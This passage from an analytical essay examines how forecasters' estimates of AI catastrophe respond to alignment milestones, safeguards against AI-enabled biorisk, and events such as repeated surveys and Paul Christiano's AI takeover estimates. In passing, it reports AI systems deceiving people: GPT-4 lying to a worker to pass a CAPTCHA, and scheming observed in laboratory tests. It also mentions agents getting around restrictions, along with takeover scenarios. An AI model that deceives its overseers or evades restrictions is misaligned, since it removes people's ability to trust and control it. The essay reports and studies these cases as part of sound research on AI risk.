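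The superforecasters' lower figures later made Carlsmith only somewhat more sceptical of high estimates. Carlsmith had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower numbers and did not find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith reports being substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic.

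### What easier alignment does to the total

In a model that multiplies its premises, halving any one of them halves the total. Suppose research convinces Carlsmith that the chance of alignment being much harder is 20%, not 40%. If nothing else changes:

65% × 80% × 20% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 2.6%

The total falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. Halving the superforecasters' 58% would reduce their product from 0.21% to 0.10%. If their overall estimate fell in proportion, it would drop from 1% to 0.5%. The relative risk is 0.5 in every case, regardless of the starting estimate.

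This shows how the total depends on the premise's probability, but not how much a particular research result would change that probability. A good interpretability paper might lower Carlsmith's 40% only to 36%, which would bring the total to 4.6%. A generally accepted solution to alignment might lower the 40% almost to zero. Forecasters would still have to judge how much each milestone shows about the difficulty of alignment, which is the hardest part of FRI's question.

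A complete solution would reduce the product to zero, but Carlsmith did not think the risk would vanish, because the six premises leave out some routes to catastrophe. For example, someone might deploy a misaligned system by accident even though aligned ones were easy to build. Carlsmith would have added perhaps one or two percentage points for scenarios outside the premises. The total would then be 6% to 7%, and a solution that did not affect those scenarios would reduce it to 1% to 2%.

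In an online exchange with Bensinger, Carlsmith allowed for a larger remainder, saying that cases that violate the premises about incentives or alignment might account for up to about half of the risk. If they accounted for half and research had no effect on them, halving the probability of the alignment premise would reduce the total risk by only a quarter.

The calculation also assumes that the probabilities of the later premises stay the same, which they may not. Suppose half of the worlds in which alignment is difficult are moderately hard, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the other half are very hard, with a 39.4% chance. The average is 24.7%, as in Carlsmith's model. Research that solves only the moderately hard cases would halve the probability of the alignment premise but leave the very hard cases. The total would fall from 5.1% to 4.1%, a drop of only a fifth.

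The error could also go in the other direction, with the total falling by more than half. People would have a better chance of recovering from a serious failure if they knew how to build an aligned replacement that performed just as well. The same research could then lower both the probability that alignment is difficult and the probability of a permanent loss of power.

### A modelled halving and a stated zero

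When a model multiplies the probabilities of its premises, making alignment half as likely to be difficult should halve even a very low estimate of catastrophe. The model predicts a larger fall if alignment is solved, but when Rosenberg and colleagues asked their sceptics directly about a solution, the median estimate did not change.

Rounding probably explains little of this, even though a drop from 0.1% to 0.05% is easy to ignore. The sceptics' median fell to 0.05% on the question about a collapse in AI investment, so they were able and willing to report a halving. Some might still have thought a smaller change was not worth reporting.

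A more plausible explanation is that the sceptics attributed much of their remaining risk to causes other than misalignment. The question in FRI's debate covered any existential catastrophe caused by AI, which could include people using AI to develop or control terrible weapons. Carlsmith's model covers only AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. If a sceptic put the total risk at 0.1% and attributed a fifth of it to misalignment, a perfect solution to misalignment would lower the estimate only to 0.08%. The sceptics' median value of information implied an update of about that size.

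The sceptics' other answers give this some support. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' most informative questions tended to be about lethal technologies and about demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Lethal technologies would be dangerous even if every AI system obeyed its user. But the questions about power-seeking suggest that at least some sceptics attributed part of the risk to misalignment, so other dangers may not explain the whole difference.

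Links between the premises could explain more of it. The Good Judgment superforecasters thought that catastrophe was very unlikely even if alignment was difficult. Someone with that view might expect disaster only if the technical problem is exceptionally hard or developers are exceptionally reckless. Researchers are unlikely to solve a problem that hard, and developers that reckless may ignore a solution. A milestone would then mostly help in scenarios where this person already expected no catastrophe, so their estimate would hardly change.

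It is also unclear whether any one forecaster holds both of these views. The two projects drew on different groups, and nobody in the Good Judgment project had to say how their overall estimate would change after an alignment breakthrough. The halving is an inference from their premises, and at least two of the September reviewers gave totals that did not follow from their own premises. Someone who accepted the arithmetic might still not apply it to FRI's milestone if they pictured that milestone as a theoretical result with little effect on real systems.

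The concerned group's expected fall from 25% to 2% is much closer to what a model that multiplies the probabilities of each step would predict if nearly all of the risk depends on alignment being difficult. Respondents to Bensinger's survey were also worried about AI, but they thought on average that at least a quarter of the misalignment risk would remain after an enormous research effort. These results are compatible because Bensinger's survey asked about an effort, which can fail, whereas FRI's question supposed that researchers had found a solution.

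## Forecasts about safeguards that are actually in place

A solution to alignment lowers the risk from AI only if developers use it, so a forecaster who imagines one also has to guess whether they would. Researchers can remove that guess by asking forecasters to assume that companies and governments are already applying a particular measure. The best example is about epidemics that people cause with AI's help, where the danger is misuse by people rather than AI systems with their own aims.

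### An epidemic in 2028

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts included heads of molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity researchers at think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Most (59%) reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

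Participants gave a baseline estimate and then said how it would change if large language models had certain abilities. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. In two others, AI had enabled non-experts to make live influenza virus, 10% of them in one scenario and 50% in the other.

For the influenza scenarios, participants also supposed that two kinds of safeguard were in force. First, the most advanced AI models would have to be proprietary, so that outsiders couldn't download and modify them, and would have protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen customers and orders for suspicious requests.

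| What forecasters supposed | Median expert's risk for 2028 | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, with both safeguards in force | 0.4% | 1.3 |

The safeguards would lower the median expert's estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, a relative risk of 0.32, and cancel about nine tenths of the increase from the new ability. In the scenario with 10% of non-experts, the two safeguards together would also bring the risk back close to the baseline.

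According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters and the experts gave similar answers about AI's abilities, and both groups thought safeguards could nearly offset the added risk. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the median AI expert's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's.

The median estimate rose slightly more in the scenario where a model matched virologists on a test than in the one where it enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus, although the second seems a much greater feat. Experts may have thought that a model which did so well on the test could help with many other pathogens. They may also have answered each question without comparing it with the others, in which case small differences between the scenarios mean little.

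The 0.4% figure also combines the effects of a safeguard on AI and one unrelated to AI. Screening DNA orders would work the same way if the customer had learned the biology from a textbook, so the fall can't all be credited to safer models.

### A test passed early and a trial that disappointed

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the best team of virologists until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' conditional forecast implied that their 2028 estimate should rise from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

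A later FRI survey suggests that forecasters did not become so worried. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists surveyed after August 2025. The median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage. The surveys had different samples, and some participants may not have known about the test result or may have been counting on new safeguards. Still, if people react less to a real test result than to an imagined one, they might also react less to a real safeguard.

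Forecasts of the baseline risk also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Effects that look large beside the median, such as the drop from 1.25% to 0.4%, are small compared with this disagreement.

FRI ran this second survey because Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI's use in biology, was conducting a randomised trial. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only internet access, while the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those with language models. The difference was not statistically significant.

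The median forecaster had predicted 12% and 27%. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. These differences could be due to chance. Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would pass a written virology test, but overestimated how much AI from about the same period would help a beginner in the laboratory.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results and one another's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. Among the 15 forecasters who had best predicted the trial's results, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasters were responding to evidence that AI was less useful than people had thought.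 Because the trial didn't compare models with and without safeguards, these changes don't show whether safeguards work.

Forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the group with language models and only 5% of the other group succeeded, and 1.3% if half the participants succeeded. The second figure is almost the same as the 1.25% that experts in the first study gave if half of non-experts could make influenza. The similarity could mean that such forecasts are fairly stable, but the forecasters may have been responding more to the words "half of novices" than to what the novices could do, since the trial's tasks are only part of what it takes to make a virus.

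### Lone attackers and cybercrime

A model of bioterrorism gives a similar increase in risk from AI. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. He starts with the number of people who might have the means, and estimates what share of them could make a virus, would escape detection and would try, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic.

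In Righetti's main scenario, AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza and also helps plan attacks. Without further safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by such an attacker rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. FRI helped run that survey, so it is not fully independent of the other forecasts.

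In a model like this, the risk would halve if DNA screening stopped half of the people who would otherwise succeed and nothing else changed. To bring the risk from 1% back to 0.15%, safeguards would have to prevent 85% of these epidemics. Righetti expects safeguards to reduce the risk significantly, but the estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range for the scenario with advanced AI runs from 0.15%, which is the central estimate without such AI, to 13%.

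Righetti also worries that AI could help attackers get around existing defences, including DNA screening. The FRI question leaves this out, since its experts supposed only that AI could teach people to make influenza. If an AI could do both well, the remaining risk might be above 0.4% even with the same rules in force.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

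The $24 billion difference is roughly the most that safeguards on advanced AI could prevent, but the experts weren't asked how much of it safeguards would prevent. The biology result may not apply to these losses. Many respondents expected them to come mainly from fraud using faked video and audio and messages written for each victim, and a fraudster doesn't need to order materials from a specialist company that might refuse.

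### A measure in use and a result in research

The two safeguards would lower the biology experts' estimate by 68%. An alignment solution would produce a larger fall, of 92% (a relative risk of 0.08), in the concerned group of FRI's 2023 debate. The experts' average answers implied a smaller fall, of roughly 40%, for the existence of an aligned AGI. The sharpest contrast is between the debate's sceptics, whose median did not change, and the superforecasters in the biology study, who expected safeguards to reduce the risk a great deal.

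Those superforecasters may have been different people with different views. But the questions also differed in ways that would make a safeguard look more effective even to the same person.

The biology question was about a specific threat, so a forecaster could picture a person asking a model for help, being refused, and then failing to buy the DNA. Someone judging an alignment solution has to decide which of many possible catastrophes it would prevent. The biology question also required only 100,000 deaths, so forecasters did not have to believe that AI could help kill almost everyone, an idea many sceptics found implausible.

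Forecasters also had to judge only whether the safeguards would hold in 2028, rather than through new technology and changes of government until 2100. And they saw more risk for the safeguards to remove. The median expert gave the epidemic a 0.3% chance in a single year, three times the chance that the median sceptic in the debate gave an AI catastrophe over the rest of the century.

More importantly, participants considered the safeguards only after supposing that AI had become dangerous. A forecaster might put the overall risk at 0.3%, with a 10% chance that AI will enable half of non-experts to make influenza and a risk of 1.25% if it does. The risk if it doesn't must then be about 0.19%. Safeguards that lower the 1.25% to 0.4%, and make no difference otherwise, would reduce the overall risk to about 0.21%. The same opinion of the safeguards therefore implies a 68% fall in risk if AI gains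 this capability, but a 28% fall in the overall risk.

The debate's question about an alignment solution didn't specify that powerful AI had arrived. A sceptic who thought dangerous AI unlikely before 2100 would therefore have averaged the solution's benefit over many futures in which it wasn't needed.

The final difference is that the biology question was about safeguards already in use. Suppose it had instead been about researchers inventing effective safeguards, and the same forecaster thought there was a 40% chance that companies and governments would apply them. Given dangerous AI, the expected risk would be 40% × 0.4% + 60% × 1.25%, or 0.91%, a fall of only 27%. If the question also left open whether AI had become dangerous, the overall risk would fall from 0.3% to about 0.27%, or by 11%.

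The 40% figure is invented, but forecasters don't treat adoption as certain. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

This arithmetic treats 1.25% as the risk without the safeguards. If the experts already thought the safeguards might be in force when they gave that figure, they expected a larger effect than the arithmetic shows. For example, if they gave even odds that both were in force, the risk without them would be 2.1%, and applying them would cut it by about 80%. The same issue hardly matters for an alignment solution, because forecasters thought one so unlikely that the possibility barely affected their overall estimates.

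### Misuse and misalignment

The biology forecasts can't show how well safeguards would work against misaligned AI. Protections against jailbreaks are meant to stop people from getting dangerous help from AI. They would do little about a system that caused harm without anyone asking it to, and such a system might also look for weaknesses in the rules constraining it.

Like the debate's policy forecasts, these forecasts may not measure the safeguards' causal effect. If forecasters imagined governments passing a screening law in response to an attempted attack, they would give a higher risk with the law in force, which would make the law look less effective than it was.

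Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that FRI is working on a way to study how conditional and causal forecasts differ. Its researchers use Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. They can then compare the forecast effects of the change with its actual effects. The forecasters are AI models, which could answer questions about far more combinations of conditions than people have patience for. But when FRI tested such models about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

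In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), forecasts from four leading AI models put the chance that AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.47%. The figure would be about 1.4 times as high if AI progress over the next six months was at the 75th percentile of each model's forecast. As in the cybercrime survey, the condition concerns AI capabilities rather than safeguards.

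Researchers will need many years of real outcomes to judge whether the experts were right about safeguards. At 1.25% a year, an epidemic of this kind would occur about once in 80 years, and at 0.4%, about once in 250. The probability of a decade without one would be 88% at the higher rate and 96% at the lower, so such a decade would provide very little evidence about whether the safeguards had worked. Researchers could learn more, and sooner, from trials that measure how often safeguards stop people from getting help, although someone would still have to estimate how many epidemics that prevents.

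## Whether estimates have moved as results and warnings arrived

Some of the events that FRI's participants imagined in 2023 have now happened, and others are close to their deadlines. Participants said how much each event would change their estimates of catastrophe, so in principle researchers can compare those statements with the same people's current estimates, even though nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet.

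### Five questions from 2023 in December 2026

The question about a deceptive AI system has almost certainly resolved positively. McCaslin and colleagues set out three ways this could happen by 2030. An official inquiry into an unintended action could report that a leading laboratory's system had, or might have, deceived the people in charge of it. A panel could find that a system had hidden its plans while causing at least $10,000 of damage. Or a top laboratory could report that one of its best systems had behaved deceptively. Laboratories have since made such reports more than once. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI reported behaviour consistent with scheming (pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else) in controlled tests of its own models and its competitors'.

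The superforecasters put the chance of a deceptive system by 2030 at only 32% on average, although the question, taken literally, had already been settled. In March 2023, four months before the survey, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model, to get help with a CAPTCHA, told an online worker that it was not a robot and had poor eyesight. The superforecasters were probably imagining something more serious.

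They also expected such a system to triple their estimates of extinction risk. If they agree that the later reports describe such a system, an initial estimate of 0.25% should now be about 0.8%. FRI does not appear to have asked them for new estimates since.

The question of whether evaluators would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down is still open, and no evaluator appears to have published a conclusion covering all three abilities. In 2026, laboratories disclosed several incidents in which AI agents got around restrictions. These incidents are relevant to parts of the question, but getting around a restriction does not necessarily show that an agent could survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

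Even a positive answer might not mean much to some participants. James, one of the sceptics in the debate, pointed out that models might have the three abilities only in a weak form and never use them outside a test. He also thought the finding would lead people to work harder on alignment and guardrails.

The two interpretability milestones for 2027 also seem unresolved. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year, so the deadline is either a few weeks or about a year away. Both depend heavily on expert opinion, which someone would have to collect.

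Some of the milestones' conditions are worded so loosely that researchers may already have met them. For example, editing a model's internals is one way to meet part of the "major progress in interpretability" milestone. Read literally, that includes fine-tuning, in which developers train a model a little further on examples of what they want. Fine-tuning is routine and requires no understanding of how the model works. A sensible judge would probably insist on a more precise edit, and the milestone also requires a prize-winning paper or a favourable expert verdict.

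The "great technical alignment feat" milestone has a similar loophole. One of its three qualifying benchmarks tests object detection in images, and alignment researchers might well agree that an ordinary object detector has no substantial alignment problems. The milestone could therefore be met without the breakthrough the expert had hoped for. FRI's main survey included neither milestone, so their resolution could test only the superforecasters' one-minute answers.

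In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that OpenAI would declare by 30 June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, the same chance as in September 2025. OpenAI had created its Superalignment team to solve these challenges but disbanded it in May 2024, less than a year after announcing the project. A market on the forecasting site Manifold, *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, resolved "no" that same month, although it could have stayed open until 2027.

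If OpenAI misses the deadline, forecasters will learn almost nothing about how well they predicted their own updates, because missing such an unlikely milestone should hardly change their estimates. An unexpected event would test those predictions much better.

One such event may have just happened. Participants in the 2023 debate considered whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both the Hilbert and Millennium lists, and mathematicians have had an AI-assisted proof of it since November 2026. For the proof to count under Rosenberg and colleagues' rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to agree that prompts to an AI system had produced its key pieces.

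The median concerned participant had given this a 10% chance, and the median sceptic 20%. Neither group thought it would matter much. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.75% if it didn't, while the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. Researchers could now test whether a major mathematical result changed participants' estimates as little as these figures imply.

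### Repeated surveys

The longest series of comparable estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asked them how likely the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity was to be extremely bad, with human extinction as an example. The median answer was 5% each time.

Respondents' expectations about the speed of AI progress changed much more than their estimates of catastrophe. Their combined forecast in 2022 gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, and a year later that date had moved to 2047. If catastrophe estimates depended mainly on how soon powerful AI would arrive, they should have risen too. But the two surveys had different samples, with replies from 738 people who had published at two conferences in the 2022 survey and 2,778 from six conferences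 and journals in the 2023 survey. Respondents may also choose 5% to mean "unlikely but worth worrying about", which would make the median slow to change.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) should eventually provide better evidence, because it surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. When the institute announced the panel in November 2025, it had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from the opening wave in the summer of 2025.

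In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, panel members estimated the risk of catastrophe. The definition was the same as in the 2022 tournament: the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panel members gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. The table compares the median expert's answers with those of the tournament's AI experts.

| AI catastrophe by | Tournament, 2022 | LEAP, 2026, if progress is slow | LEAP, 2026, if progress is rapid |
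|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2% | 10% |

For 2100, even the estimate for rapid progress is below the tournament's 12%. The figure is probably lower because FRI asked different experts, not because experts became less worried during four years in which AI advanced faster than most of them expected. The tournament's 12% came from 30 experts in a group with unusually strong links to effective altruism. LEAP's panel is about ten times as large and includes economists and policy specialists.

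The figures for 2030 don't show that experts have become more worried either, although LEAP's estimate for rapid progress is almost three times the tournament's. The LEAP experts assumed rapid progress, while the tournament's experts made no such assumption. The tournament's experts were also looking eight years ahead, and LEAP's only about four.

The LEAP answers show how much experts think the pace of AI progress matters. Assuming rapid progress multiplies the median estimate for 2100 by five and raises the share of all global catastrophic risk that the median expert attributes to AI from about 30% to 67%. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave less time for policy and society to adapt. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave includes no question about a result in alignment research, so there is no comparable figure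 for how much such a result would lower the risk.

Panel members expected warnings. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster's figure was 70%, and the public's was 35%. So superforecasters' low estimates of extinction in other studies don't seem to come from a belief that AI is harmless. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity, so a warning could partly reassure them.

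In the same wave, panel members estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order might reasonably have changed a forecaster's mind about government action, but it did not count towards the question because Anthropic had already released the models.

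A survey's reported results can also change without anyone's opinion changing. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that it presented one result as a direct estimate of how likely a scenario was, although the question would resolve according to other people's judgements. FRI revised its report. Anyone comparing the original wording with a later wave could have mistaken the correction for a change in forecasters' views.

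### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

Some questions in the 2022 tournament have already resolved, and many of the sceptics in later studies by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) took part in that tournament. In September 2025, FRI announced the first accuracy results for its 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

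Participants had predicted the best AI scores by mid-2025 on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). They had also predicted when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average across the four questions, experts had given a probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

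The results on the four questions about AI progress suggest that superforecasters were too slow to expect new capabilities. This evidence is limited because there are only four questions, and they are not independent, since a general advance in language models would raise scores on all of them. The finding is relevant to the sceptics' estimates because some sceptics thought that AI dangerous enough to cause extinction would probably not arrive before 2100.

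The tournament results are mostly evidence about forecasts of P(C), the probability of an event, and only indirectly about forecasts of P(U|C), the probability of catastrophe if that event happens. Their implications for conditional forecasts are less clear because a person can be bad at predicting whether something will happen but good at predicting how they would react if it did.

An error in P(C) can still make the overall estimate too low. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, gives a dangerous AI capability a 1% chance of appearing by 2030, and says the risk would be 1% if it did. The risk without the capability is then about 0.09%. If the sceptic has underestimated AI progress and the capability really has a 20% chance, the overall risk should be:

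20% × 1% + 80% × 0.09% = 0.27%

The estimate almost triples, even though the sceptic's view of how dangerous the capability would be has not changed. A forecaster who kept failing to predict AI advances would therefore have reason to raise their overall estimate before any warning arrived. But FRI found no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, so the results don't justify adopting the estimates of the most accurate short-run forecasters.

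### Paul Christiano's estimate

The debate's question is whether at least three of five alignment researchers would halve their estimates by 2030, and Paul Christiano is one of the five. He helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback, heads the Alignment Research Center, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began a series of lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

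A week later, in an interview Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceeded at full speed without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports a figure near 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps.

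These estimates are much higher than Christiano's earlier ones. In April 2023, while FRI's debate was under way, Christiano published a 22% probability of an AI takeover, with no deadline. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

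The question about the five researchers remains open, partly because an AI takeover that left most people alive might not count as an existential catastrophe under FRI's definition. Still, it is hard to see how Christiano's estimate of existential catastrophe could have halved. Unless that changes by 2030, three of the other four would have to halve theirs for the answer to be yes.

Riley, a concerned participant in the debate, had given the researchers a 20% chance of becoming less worried. If Christiano's statement lowered that chance to 5%, Riley's estimate of catastrophe should rise only from 30% to about 32.9%, based on Riley's answers in the debate.

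But Riley might reasonably react more strongly than this. The question groups researchers whose estimates stay the same with those whose estimates double, and FRI didn't ask participants what they would think if the researchers became much more worried. Riley's 33.8% for the case in which the researchers don't become less worried therefore averages over several kinds of bad news, and Christiano's is one of the worse kinds.

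Christiano's reasons concern speed and security. In the interview with Patel, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues at its current pace, and worried that security at the leading laboratories was too weak to stop someone stealing it. Alignment research could be going well without removing either concern. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants the laboratories to stop their work on better algorithms immediately.

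Christiano isn't optimistic about alignment research either. According to Patel's summary, he expects current methods, such as better ways of grading a model's work, to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single approach gives people better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. If they do, the milestone that the concerned group found so reassuring might arrive only after the danger had begun.

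### Asking the same people again

No published study appears to have asked people how an alignment milestone would change their estimate of catastrophe, waited to see whether the milestone was reached, and then asked them again. The updates participants predicted in both FRI studies are therefore untested. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether the new estimates match the conditional ones.

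The closest thing to such a test so far is the biology survey that FRI repeated after the laboratory trial, but it shows little about how people would respond to success in alignment. Repeated surveys like LEAP can show that someone's estimate has changed, but researchers also need to know how that person had expected it to change.

FRI could start before 2030 by asking its superforecasters whether they accept that a laboratory has reported a deceptive system and, if so, whether their estimates have tripled. It could also ask the debate's participants about the Riemann hypothesis. Neither event is a success in alignment research, but the answers would show how well the respondents predict their own reactions.

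The results would be hard to interpret because much else has happened since 2023. Suppose a superforecaster's estimate has risen from 0.25% to 0.8%, as they predicted it would in response to a deceptive system. They might have ignored the reports of deception and reacted to faster AI progress instead. Someone whose estimate hasn't moved might have raised it after those reports and lowered it again when governments began to act. Asking people which events changed their minds would help a little, although they may not remember accurately.

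Shorter intervals would make this easier. LEAP surveys its members roughly every month. It could ask them for conditional forecasts about an alignment result expected within weeks, such as an outside evaluation of a new model, and repeat the question just after the result appeared. With hundreds of experts, it could also compare those who were surprised by the result with those who had expected it. Reactions to such a modest result would still be weak evidence of how anyone would react to a full solution to alignment.

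## What a small update can mean

Someone who hears that forecasters barely react to research milestones could easily conclude that forecasters think alignment research is nearly useless. That conclusion depends on several premises:

- Forecasters' estimates of catastrophe would barely change if researchers reached a milestone.
- The change in an estimate shows how much the forecaster thinks the milestone would reduce the risk.
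- Forecasters can predict how they would react to news of the milestone.
- If a milestone makes little difference to an estimate, the research behind it makes little difference to the risk.

The claim about small changes is true of the sceptics in FRI's 2023 debate but not of the concerned group, whose median estimate would fall from 25% to 2% if researchers solved alignment. The other premises are doubtful even for the sceptics.

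### What an event changes and what it reveals

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that participants could read the prompt in two ways. Forecasters using the "all-else-equal" reading would estimate the effect of the event with everything else held fixed. Those using the "all-things-considered" reading would also take into account what they could infer from the event about the world in 2030. Based on participants' written reasoning, the researchers believe most used the second reading, so they avoid drawing many conclusions about whether participants thought a particular event would be good or bad in itself.

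For example, Xander, a concerned participant, would have lowered their estimate to about 25% after a year in which world output grew by more than 15%. To Xander, such a year would mean that AGI, and almost certainly something far more capable, already existed and had not killed everyone. Xander didn't think growth itself makes AI safer.

Philosophers make a similar distinction between indicative and subjunctive supposition (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, *Four Approaches to Supposition*). A family that finds its front door locked in the morning can be sure that if Tom didn't lock it, someone else did. They may still doubt that someone else would have locked it if Tom hadn't. FRI's prompt is closer to the first kind of supposition, which is indicative, but finding out what research achieves requires the subjunctive kind.

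The amount a forecaster's risk estimate changes on learning of a milestone can differ greatly from the effect they think the milestone would have on the risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks powerful AI will probably arrive late in the century but might arrive soon. An alignment milestone by 2030 is more likely if powerful AI arrives soon, because capable AI systems could do much of the research. The forecaster also believes that the milestone would halve the risk whether powerful AI arrives soon or late.

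| | Powerful AI arrives soon | Powerful AI arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of reaching the milestone | 30% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the milestone | 30% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the milestone | 15% | 2.5% |

This person's overall estimate of the risk is 9%, and they give the milestone a 10% chance. If researchers reach it, the chance that powerful AI is coming soon rises from 20% to 60%, and the new estimate is:

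60% × 15% + 40% × 2.5% = 10%

The forecast rises slightly, even though the forecaster thinks the milestone halves the risk regardless of when AI arrives. If someone gave researchers the same result without changing when AI arrives, the risk would be 5%, compared with 10% if researchers never got it.

Riley saw a similar mix of good and bad news in the question about dangerous capabilities, and didn't know how the two would balance out. Offsetting effects probably don't explain why an alignment solution didn't change the median sceptic's estimate, since they would have to cancel almost exactly for several people. They also can't have been strong in the concerned group, where everyone who answered would have become less worried. But they could easily hide the benefits of more modest milestones, such as a new interpretability tool, which forecasters might take mainly as a sign that AI is advancing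 quickly.

### The argument over conditional markets

The same problem arises in futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to base decisions on conditional prediction markets. In such a market, people bet on an outcome, and the organisers cancel the bets unless a stated event happens. For example, Tesla's board could compare the share price that bettors predict if it fires Elon Musk with the price they predict if it keeps him.

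The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that these prices reflect what traders would infer from a decision, which may differ from what the decision would cause. Suppose traders think that replacing Musk would help Tesla slightly, but have also heard a rumour that the board's chair wants to ruin him. If the chair fires Musk, traders will conclude that the rumour is true and that the chair may go on to damage Tesla too. The price conditional on firing Musk will therefore be low, even though traders think that firing him would help. Anders_H had made the general point in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015).

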